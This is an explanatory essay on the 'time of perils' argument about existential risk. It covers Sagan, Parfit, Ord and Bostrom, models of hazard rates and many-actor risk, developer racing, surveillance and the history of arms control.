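# Existential risk during a civilization's technological transition: the time of perils argument

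## The argument and the terms it uses

According to the time of perils argument, a species enters an unusually dangerous period once it has the technology to transform or destroy its planet, and the danger lasts until the species learns to restrain its power or spreads to other worlds. On this view, humanity entered the period when it invented nuclear weapons and has not yet left it. Philosophers and researchers who study human extinction use the argument to explain why the next few centuries could decide whether humanity has a long future. Some conclude that preventing humanity's destruction should take priority over nearly everything else.

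The name "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) imagined a sequence of events that might repeat itself on many worlds. A planet forms, life appears, and intelligence evolves because, up to a point, it aids survival. The intelligent species then discovers that nature obeys laws, that experiments can reveal them, and that knowing them can save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Very soon afterwards, it builds devices that can alter its whole world. Some civilizations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while the others perish.

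Sagan supported this picture with cases in which people recognized a technology's dangers decades after inventing it. Chemists invented CFCs, a family of industrial gases, in the 1920s and 1930s, but scientists didn't discover that these gases attack the ozone layer until 1974, and a worldwide ban on making them took another fifteen years. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but nobody understood the global effects of thermonuclear war until 1983. Sagan inferred that technologies now in development probably carry dangers that nobody has noticed yet, some of them perhaps worse. He was generalizing from a handful of cases, and the CFC case also offers some reassurance, since a civilization did set a limit in time.

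The same technology that lets a species wipe itself out also lets it leave its planet, and Sagan thought this coincidence made the present extraordinary. Someone who landed on Earth at a random moment in its history would have less than one chance in 10 million of arriving now. The figure comes from dividing a few centuries by Earth's age of 4.5 billion years. It measures how rare such a moment is, but not how dangerous it is.

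Sagan also thought that humanity could not escape the dangerous period by giving up advanced technology. He expected that a society that returned to simple farming would need severe controls on knowledge to stay there. Those controls would invite abuse and then revolt, and any group that broke the rules would gain an advantage. A return to hunting and gathering would be worse, because the Earth could feed at most a few tens of millions of hunter-gatherers. Either society would also be helpless against the next large asteroid.

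### From technological adolescence to the precipice

Sagan had used a related image since the 1970s. *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, his late-1970s article on the search for radio signals from other civilizations, describes the dangerous stage as "technological adolescence", when a species can already destroy itself but has not learned restraint. Sagan reasoned that a society slightly less advanced than ours has no radio astronomy, so any message that reaches Earth almost certainly comes from a civilization well ahead of ours, which must have survived its own adolescence. A single message, even before anyone decoded it, would therefore show that survival is possible, but not that it is likely, since civilizations that destroyed themselves send nothing.

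The philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar view from ethics. He wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", a "most dangerous and decisive period" that humanity will survive if it acts wisely. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, collects these passages and notes that Parfit asserts the claim in his written work without arguing for it. Another philosopher, John Leslie, estimated that the period of grave danger would last about 150 years. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, draws from Sagan, Parfit and Leslie the common hypothesis that existential risk is unusually high now and that a far longer period will follow in which humanity is either extinct or very safe.

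The fullest statement of the argument is *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. The book takes Sagan's passage as an epigraph and describes a widening gap between humanity's power and its wisdom. Ord calls this situation unsustainable and argues that within a few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its future. He estimates the danger at about one in six over a century. A 2026 essay on AI by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also uses Sagan's image of adolescence.

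Parfit's "hinge of history" and Sagan's "time of perils" do not always mean the same thing. MacAskill separates the time of perils from another reason for thinking the present decisive, which is the prospect of value lock-in. On that view, some coming technology, usually said to be an AI that surpasses human intelligence, will let whoever controls it fix their values for the rest of history. A century could then be a hinge even if extinction were never a serious possibility. MacAskill defines the hinge as the time when a unit of resources, spent directly, can do the most expected good, and concludes that the present is probably not that time.

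Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill's version addresses a different question from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will fill many star systems, so anyone who knew it to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. For Parfit, the hinge is a time when survival is in doubt. Mogensen reads the older texts more accurately, and the time of perils argument requires that risk be high now and much lower later, not that the present rank first among all centuries.

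### Existential catastrophe, existential risk and hazard rate

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. An existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe, so it includes extinction risk. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in this sense in 2002. He later revised the definition to specify "premature" extinction. The qualifier matters because, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity must die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and extinction that comes as late as physics allows is not a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision.

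Either extinction or existential catastrophe can occur without the other. If people evolved or altered themselves over a very long time until their descendants no longer belonged to *Homo sapiens*, the biological species would be extinct. Bostrom, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, saw no need to call this a catastrophe, because the boundaries of a biological species do not match what people have reason to value. "Humanity" in the definition therefore includes any such successors.

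The opposite case is a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in misery. Humanity can survive under such a regime, but it loses the chance of a better future. Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what remains afterwards: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a civilization that cannot escape a terrible form. In practice, usage is looser, and *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, treats existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable for its own purposes.

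How much potential must an event destroy to qualify? Greaves uses extinction as the yardstick. Write E for the expected value of the world as things stand, meaning the average over all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Write E(C) for the expected value if some event C were to happen, and E(X) for the expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

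E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would do and that 50% would also be reasonable. If immediate extinction would cost 100 units of value, an event that costs 60 counts at the lower threshold and fails at the higher one.

The comparison concerns what C would bring about. Greaves illustrates this with a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. The catastrophe happens when the regime takes over. When the subjects later learn the truth, they become more pessimistic, but the discovery did not cause the loss. An existential catastrophe could therefore have already happened without anyone outside the regime's inner circle knowing.

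The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given period, such as a year or century, if none has happened before. If the rate per century is a constant r, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses 20% per century to represent a pessimistic view. At that rate, humanity has about a 33% chance of surviving five centuries and about a one in five billion chance of surviving a hundred.

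A time of perils is a limited period in which existential risk is high, followed by lasting low risk if humanity survives it. The hazard rate that remains afterwards is the post-peril risk. Suppose the hazard rate is 20% per century for three centuries and then drops to 0.1%. The chance of surviving a hundred centuries is 0.8³ × 0.999⁹⁷, or about 46%. If the rate stayed at 20% throughout, the chance would be 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that the period of high risk ends.

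### The argument in six steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Humanity's destructive power grows quickly, because science and technology keep adding to it.
2. The wisdom and coordination that people need to control this power grow more slowly.
3. The gap between power and control opens real routes to extinction.
4. If humanity gets through the dangerous period, the risk will fall to a low level and stay there.
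5. While everyone lives on one planet, a single disaster can end everything.
6. Survival therefore comes first, ahead of any particular vision of what the future should contain.

The steps come from several writers. The gap between power and wisdom is Ord's main theme, though Sagan also raised it. Sagan's claim that every surviving civilization must eventually become spacefaring rests on step 5. Parfit stated step 6 bluntly, in a line MacAskill quotes: "What now matters most is that we avoid ending human history."

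Steps 1 to 5 are empirical, but there is much more evidence about some than others. Historians can trace the growth of weapons, and biologists can study what a pathogen might do. Step 4 is a forecast about institutions and technologies centuries from now, for which no comparable record exists. Step 2 also contains a value judgement, because calling a society wise partly means approving of its aims. Much of the step can be restated without that judgement, as a claim about how fast treaties, safety rules and scientific foresight develop compared with the dangers they address.

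Step 6 is a moral claim, and it needs two premises beyond the other five steps. The first is that losing the whole future is far worse than even a very large number of deaths, which Parfit defended by comparing a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. But Greaves notes that some theories of population ethics give little or no weight to people who would never exist, that views which put the relief of suffering far above happiness may not count extinction as bad, and that some writers think other species would be better off without humans. The second premise is that people can reduce the risk. MacAskill observes that a high risk nobody could reduce would interest historians but would not help anyone decide what to do.

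Some steps can fail without undermining the others, step 5 most easily. As MacAskill summarizes the view, the danger can end either when wisdom catches up with technology or when people spread among the planets. If distant settlements offered no protection, greater wisdom could still end the danger. Step 3 is much harder to give up, because there is no peril without some route to extinction or another existential catastrophe. But step 3 does not require every proposed route to be real. Humanity might be able to survive any nuclear war and still be vulnerable to an engineered disease.

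Step 2 is less essential than it seems, since even a careful and well-coordinated civilization could build something and discover its danger too late. But it makes step 4 harder to defend. If wisdom has lagged behind power throughout modern history, anyone who expects it to catch up within a few centuries needs to explain what will change. Sagan offered some grounds for hope, including the many social changes that nearly everyone had thought impossible, but he conceded that the task might be too difficult for us. Settling other planets, if it worked, might make humanity safer without making it wiser, which would avoid the problem.

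If step 4 fails, people still have strong reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill them and their children, but they can no longer expect most of the long future that was supposed to make prevention matter more than anything else. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls the expected fall in risk a "questionable empirical assumption" and argues that, without it, a high hazard rate makes reducing this century's risk less valuable, or at best no more valuable. The argument can also fail if the risk rises further, in which case, as MacAskill remarks, some later period might be more important than the present one.

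Each step may be plausible even if it is unlikely that all of them are true. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, examined a version in which AI is both the main danger and the main means of ending the period of danger, and divided it into four broad claims and 18 premises. They judged it reasonable to give that version a low probability because so many uncertain premises may have to be true together. They also warned that some of the 18 may be unnecessary. Their version requires more than Sagan's, which does not specify what will end the danger, but any argument of this kind becomes less probable with each uncertain step it needs. If each of the five empirical steps had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true would be about 33%.

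## How destructive power grows and reaches more hands

The argument begins with two trends. As science advances, the maximum harm anyone can do with technology increases. Tools also become cheaper and easier to use, so more people can do a given amount of harm. Nuclear weapons increased the maximum harm, but almost no one can obtain them, whereas biotechnology tools are already becoming much cheaper and easier to use.

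The largest conventional bombs of the Second World War carried a few tons of explosive. The fission bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945, which drew its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei, was equivalent to about 15,000 tons. Fusion weapons also join light nuclei together, which made much larger yields possible. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the yield of Castle Bravo, an American test of a fusion weapon in 1954, as 15 million tons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The energy of the largest bombs had grown more than a million times in about a decade.

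Very few people have gained control of nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have such weapons. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician Sotos (2017) counts only two people who could end civilization with them, the leaders of the United States and Russia. The number may have been higher at times. Bostrom cites accounts that American officers several ranks below the president had authority to launch during part of the Cold War, and that the leaders of the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.

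### Cheaper tools and wider skills

The price of reading a human genome has fallen more than ten-million-fold, from €2.5 billion for the first one in 2003 to as little as €100 to €200 now, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two*. The price of writing DNA, which matters more to anyone who wants to make an organism, has fallen much less. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports a drop from $4 per base, or letter of the genetic code, in 2003 to $0.04 in 2023. In August 2026, BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) found four suppliers advertising between $0.07 and $0.15, with a median of $0.11. These prices may not cover the same products, but they give no sign that the fall has continued since 2023. Progress is also hard for outsiders to measure, since companies have released no new synthesis instruments or relevant performance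 figures since 2008, according to *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025).

Estimates of how many people have the necessary skills are rough. In testimony to the US Congress, the biologist Esvelt (2021) estimated that over 5,000 people with doctorates could make most known viruses. He started from two million graduates in the life sciences and bioengineering, then assumed that one in twenty had relevant training and that one in twenty of those had enough skill and practice. Both fractions are guesses, and doubling each would quadruple the estimate. Most known viruses could not cause a pandemic, so the count measures skill more than danger. A year later, in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt forecast that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to start a new pandemic alone.

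AI might extend this power to people without such training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks modeled on work with viruses. Half could use the internet and leading AI models with safety filters switched off; the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI users tended to get further before they failed, and a pooled analysis estimated that they were about 1.4 times as successful as the others on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hands-on skill was evidently still a barrier in 2025, but AI models have improved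 considerably since then, and the experiment did not test how much they help trained biologists.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that n actors can each cause a catastrophe, and that each does so with probability p in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them acts in a year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ np,

where the approximation holds as long as np is small. The expected wait is about 1/(np) years.

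If a million actors (n) each have a one in a hundred million chance (p) of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the annual risk is np = 10⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.01, or 1%. The expected wait for a catastrophe is a century, but the chance of one reaches 50% after about 69 years and 63% after 100. Yet almost all of these people are harmless, since the chance that a particular person causes a catastrophe during a fifty-year career is one in two million.

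Both trends raise n, the number of actors able to do enough harm. It grows when skills spread and when a technology that many people already use becomes more destructive. If n rises tenfold, p, the average chance that an actor attacks in a given year, must fall tenfold to keep the risk the same. Individuals can differ widely from that average. A million people who each have a one in a hundred million chance of attacking each year pose the same risk as a million people of whom one has a 1% chance and the rest would never attack.

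Sotos used the same product to estimate how long technical civilizations last, which is the term L in Drake's equation for the number of civilizations that could communicate across the galaxy. He writes E for the number of actors and P for the yearly probability that each one sets off its weapon. A single use ends the civilization, so the probability that it survives for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). The median lifetime is about 0.7/(EP) years, and the mean is less than 1/(EP). A civilization counts as ended when it can no longer communicate between stars, whether through extinction or a lasting collapse.

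To estimate how large E might become, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, nearly 180,000 of them on five or more papers. Few of these people could engineer a dangerous organism, but he argued that a handful of innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. If P were one in ten million, civilization would then have a 1% chance of ending within ten years and a median lifetime of about 700 years. If E grows by 1% a year, a median lifetime of 600 years falls to about 190.

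Sotos concludes from such figures that the median survival time is decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about human behavior. He has data that bear on E, but he assumes the values for P. With the same 10,000 actors and a P of one in a trillion, the median would be 70 million years.

The result also depends on assuming that a single attack is enough. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper, in which ten billion people each have a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Those numbers imply about a thousand attacks in the first year, yet humanity lasts 8,000 years on average before it falls below 4,000 people. This is probably because each attack also kills potential attackers, and the survivors multiply again before the next one.

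### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom approaches the same danger without assigning probabilities. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, or beneficial, and others have been various shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

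The main thought experiment in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", called "easy nukes", begins in 1933, when Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. In this version of history, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could have kept silent, but other physicists would soon have had the same idea. If the government had closed physics departments, the dismissed researchers would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. A ban on the materials would have come too late to stop people from hiding some. Extortionists, nihilists and the curious would have destroyed cities until societies either imposed severe surveillance or collapsed. It was luck that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make.

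Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, and no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems that involve vital security interests. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

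"Devastation" means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that global economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. Such an event need not be an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity's long-term survival were never at risk. Bostrom mentions a stronger version about existential catastrophe but does not defend it. He considers even the weaker version an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

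Easy nukes are an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause it. The less harm each attack does, the easier attacks must be for this to happen. Bostrom imagines a case in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb, and he expects most cities would survive. If the same effort produced a disease that killed billions, he expects civilization would probably fall within a few years.

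A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors a strong incentive to cause destruction. One example is a "safe first strike", in which each of two rival nuclear powers could destroy all of the other's weapons in a surprise attack. Either side might then attack for fear that the other would strike first. During the Cold War, submarines that were hard to find made such an attack much less attractive. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons, and the total is devastating. Global warming would have been an example if the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that the world faced a rise of 15 or 20°C.

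Type-0 covers accidents that even cautious, well-coordinated people would fail to prevent, because nobody has noticed the technology's danger. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that starts converting the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 6 megatons, but the explosion was two and a half times as large because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing.

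Only Type-1 fits the np model well. Two governments with a strong reason to attack first may be more dangerous than thousands of people with no reason to attack.

### Whether defense keeps up

New technology also helps people protect themselves, and better defenses reduce the number of actors who could attack successfully. Researchers use the term "offense-defense balance" for how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modeled ground invasions and cyberattacks to see how this balance changes as both sides invest more. In both cases, increasing investment favored the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high. For example, if both sides search software only briefly for flaws, attackers will probably find some that defenders miss, but few such flaws remain once both have searched almost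 exhaustively.

Biology may not follow this pattern. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers at once. But as Sotos points out, people facing a new disease must detect the outbreak, identify the cause, and then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy before the disease takes hold. AI could speed up part of this work, but *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is limited evidence, but it does take time to deliver a remedy after discovering it.

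Sotos adds that after countering one attack, defenders might have to start again on the next. If a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, civilization would be exposed for a million years. This assumes that every attack needs its own defense, but some defenses, such as better protective equipment, work against many diseases at once.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay replying to Bostrom, argues that faster progress can make people safer. If every dangerous technology has a later antidote, faster progress shortens the period of exposure. At a 1% yearly risk, the chance of catastrophe is about 40% over 50 years and about 22% over 25 years. But if faster progress also doubles the yearly risk, the benefit disappears, because the chance over 25 years is again about 40%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects a sudden acceleration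 of technology to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly for many years, although it accepts that technology also protects. Some dangers may also have no antidote. Bostrom suggests that nuclear weapons could be among them, and the failure of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down incoming Soviet missiles, supports this view.

### Whether anyone would attack

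Few groups have ever tried to kill on a catastrophic scale. A University of Maryland database contains more than 517 cases since 1990 in which violent groups or individuals outside government pursued or tried to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to an article from the US National Defense University's publisher (NDU Press, 2018). The article lists 400 chemical cases and 107 biological ones. START (2025), a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, found that such people generally lack biological skills, and that sophisticated biological efforts are extremely uncommon and confined to criminals with inside access. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda are worrying exceptions. Both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them.

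We cannot conclude from this record that p is low enough. Even if we generously assume that all 5,000 people in Esvelt's estimate could have caused a catastrophe in each of the past five years, the fact that none did would rule out only values of p above roughly one in 8,000 a year, at 95% confidence. In the worked example, a p less than one ten-thousandth of that produced a risk of 1% a year.

It is also unclear how p changes as n grows. Someone who acquires a dangerous skill during an ordinary medical career probably has no wish to misuse it, so adding such people lowers the average. Governments may also tighten controls as a danger becomes obvious. But years of training give teachers and employers a chance to notice a dangerous person, and that check is lost when a technology no longer requires training.

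Nor do people act independently. One attack may inspire others, and a war or an extremist movement can change many people's intentions at once. Uncertainty about a value of p shared by all actors also matters, because it raises the chance of long-term survival. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero or two in a hundred million. With a million actors, the risk in the first year is still 1%, but the chance of surviving 500 years is about 50%, compared with less than 1% in the simple model with p fixed at the average. Sotos states that letting P vary around its average would only shorten a civilization's life. This is true when P differs between actors, but uncertainty about a value they all share has the opposite effect.

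### Surveillance, global governance and the risk of tyranny

In the np model, halving p halves the risk, so reducing the number of people who want to attack looks worthwhile. Bostrom, however, estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number needed to devastate civilization with a future technology lies between the old number and the new one, and nobody knows that threshold even to within several orders of magnitude. The results differ because the np model suits a technology that almost nobody would misuse, while Bostrom has in mind one so accessible that some attackers are bound to exist.

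He also considers a general halt to technological development unrealistic, though he favors delaying particular dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He thinks the two remaining remedies could stabilize most kinds of vulnerability. One is preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual or small group before it acts. The other is global governance strong enough to keep states from using a dangerous technology and to make every state police its own territory.

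To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI software reviews the recordings as they arrive, and officers intervene when the software detects something suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world economic output. He doesn't recommend building it, but argues that the possibility of a black ball gives people one reason to want such powers, which they must weigh against the reasons not to.

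The most serious of those reasons is that a government with such powers might never lose them, and a permanent tyranny can itself be an existential catastrophe. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that states have carried out most of the worst mass killings in history, including the Khmer Rouge's killing of nearly 20% of Cambodia's population. A world government would also have reason to develop dangerous weapons to stay in power, and no outside rival could restrain it. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a future ruler would only need to switch on. He suggests that several independent bodies should have to approve any use of the system, and that building one carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a crisis.

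Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could also create the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. If oppressive policing radicalizes people, it raises p even as it makes attacks harder to carry out, and governments may respond with more surveillance. His evidence is a novel and studies of totalitarian regimes, so the size of the effect is unknown. As an alternative to surveillance, he proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones.

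Whether these powers would make humanity safer depends largely on how high the risk is without them. If the risk is 1% a year, or 63% over a century, people might reasonably accept some added chance of permanent tyranny. If it is only 1% over a century, even a 2% chance of tyranny could outweigh all the harm the system prevented. People may also have to decide before they have the evidence. Bostrom notes that a surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond.

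## Why wisdom and coordination lag behind power

Growing power would be less dangerous if people became better at controlling it just as quickly. Sagan and Ord both think this has not happened, and both call what is missing wisdom. A wise civilization would foresee dangers, care enough about the distant future to spend resources on protecting it now, refrain from using some of its powers, and reach sound judgments as a group.

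Coordination is a different ability from wisdom. Two governments may both foresee the danger of a new weapon and prefer that nobody build it, yet each may build it because neither trusts the other to hold back. An inspection system that both trusted might help them, but more wisdom would not help much. A well-coordinated world could still lack wisdom and carry out a foolish plan everywhere at once.

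### Safety as a public good

Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they paid, and if one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. A lower risk of extinction is a public good for the whole world. In theory, countries will provide far too little of such goods, because each would rather leave the cost to others.

Suppose a program to detect new diseases costs $10 billion and brings safety worth $100 billion to the world's population. A country with 5% of the world's people receives $5 billion of that benefit. If it pays for the whole program, it loses $5 billion, although the world gains $90 billion. Acting alone, the country would pay only for programs whose worldwide benefit is at least 20 times their cost.

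If all countries shared the cost in proportion to population, this country would pay $0.5 billion for a benefit of $5 billion. But it would do better if the others funded the program without it, since it would get the same $5 billion benefit without paying. Every country can reason the same way, so the program may never start.

The problem is worse because future generations would receive much of the benefit but cannot pay or vote. If people alive today receive a tenth of the benefit, the country's present citizens get 0.5% of the total, so a government that serves only them would not fund a program unless its total benefit was at least 200 times its cost.

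### Why careful rivals still race

Rivals in a race have a reason to create danger, whereas free riders only fail to contribute to safety. For example, two developers might compete for a technology worth 100 units. If both take precautions, they split the prize with no risk of disaster. If only one skips them, it wins 90 of the 100 units unless there is a disaster. Each developer that skips precautions adds an independent 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table shows each developer's expected winnings, with the first developer's figure first.

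| | Second takes care | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| **First takes care** | 50, 50 | 8, 72 |
| **First races** | 72, 8 | 32, 32 |

If the second developer takes care, the first can expect 72 from racing and 50 from taking care. If the second races, the first can expect 32 from racing and 8 from taking care. Racing is better for each developer whatever the other does, so both race. Each can then expect 32 instead of the 50 they would get if both took care, and the world faces a 36% chance of disaster. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers may understand it perfectly and still be unable to solve it on their own.

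Foresight can change the developers' incentives if the danger is great enough. If each racer added more than about a 44% chance of disaster, a developer that expected its rival to take care would do the same. That threshold is very high, partly because a disaster counts in the table as no worse than winning nothing. At the original 20%, a developer would also match a careful rival if it put the harm from a disaster at more than 110 units. But both developers have to be convinced of the danger. One that thinks the risk is small will still race, and its rival may then have reason to race too.

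### Short terms and no second chance

Elected leaders have little to gain from preventing rare disasters. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, a leader with a four-year term has about a 4% chance of facing it in office. A protective program that takes ten years to complete will use public money and lose that leader votes before it protects anyone. Voters also cannot easily tell a precaution that worked from one that was never necessary.

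Institutions can offset some of this impatience. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad mentions citizens' assemblies that represent future generations and government commissioners who protect their interests. He accepts that such reforms have drawn more attention to climate change, but doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are. Voters do tolerate some patient institutions, such as the independent central banks that in many countries can raise interest rates even when an election is near. But people came to accept these banks after living through high inflation, and no one would survive extinction to make reforms afterwards.

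Most safety rules come from trial and error. Investigators study each plane crash, and engineers and airlines then change aircraft or training. This works because a crash leaves evidence and almost everyone in society survives to use it. No one would survive extinction to learn from it, so people can learn only from theory, smaller accidents and near misses. The United States and the Soviet Union learned from one near miss, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and within a year they had set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. But people can also conclude from a near miss that the existing safeguards worked.

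Institutions also lag further behind when a technology changes quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that four years earlier AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code, and now they write most of the code that the leading AI companies use. But AI is an extreme case. The basic designs of nuclear weapons have changed little in decades, which gave diplomats time to negotiate.

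### Civilizational virtues and the twentyfold limit

Ord hopes that humanity can outgrow these failings. He treats humanity as a single agent that is still immature and could acquire "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience, self-discipline, compassion and unity. A group can have qualities that its members lack. For example, a university can plan for a century although few of its staff do. Humanity might therefore become more patient even if the average person did not.

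Thorstad objects that Ord does not explain why we should expect humanity to acquire these virtues, or how they would reduce risk quickly and by a very large amount. He considers how much unity might achieve. A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else. But many countries, he writes, hold at least 5% of the world's population. Uniting the world would multiply the number of people each of their governments serves by at most twenty, and so make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to it. He considers this orders of magnitude too small to produce the necessary fall in risk.

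The figure comes from the same arithmetic as the free-rider example, but his population claim is wrong. Only India and China have more than 5% of the world's people. The United States has about 4%, which gives a factor of about 24, and Britain's factor is over 100. This correction weakens the argument only to a limited extent, since the largest countries matter most.

A more serious problem is that the limit applies to how important safety is to a government, not to how much risk remains. In the free-rider example, a country acting alone would spend nothing on the $10 billion program, while a united world would pay for all of it. A twentyfold rise in importance can therefore produce a much larger change in spending, and the effect on risk depends on what the money buys.

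Races are a clearer exception to the limit. If the two developers in the table merged, they would have no reason to race. The chance of disaster would fall from 36% to zero, even though the merged developer would look after only twice as many interests as each did before. Real unification would be much messier, and a world government strong enough to end all rivalry would risk permanent tyranny. Looser cooperation, through bodies such as the United Nations, leaves the rivalry in place.

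So the twentyfold figure does not limit how far unity could reduce risk. Thorstad's demand for a mechanism still stands, because humanity may not unite even if unity could make it safe. If risk fell only twentyfold, from 20% to 1% per century, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving the next hundred centuries. Thorstad allows that several virtues together might achieve more. If unity cut the risk twentyfold and patience cut it another tenfold, it would fall to 0.1% per century, but nobody has evidence for either reduction.

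### When countries and scientists held back

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which led to the ban on CFCs, is the clearest success, and every country has joined it. The incentives were unusually good. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth dozens of times the cost even if it acted alone, mainly by preventing skin cancer. The United States, with less than 5% of the world's people, therefore had reason to pay without waiting for other countries. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was developing substitutes. The treaty also gave countries reasons to join, since members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch.

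The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspection system. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because they seemed to add little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. Negotiators spent years drafting inspection rules, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ord observes that the convention's annual budget was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The ban has made such weapons disgraceful, and no state openly admits to having them, but it could not stop a powerful state from cheating.

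Compliance with nuclear arms control was easier to check. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines, and later treaties added on-site inspections. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, although the end of the Cold War probably contributed as much as the treaties. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

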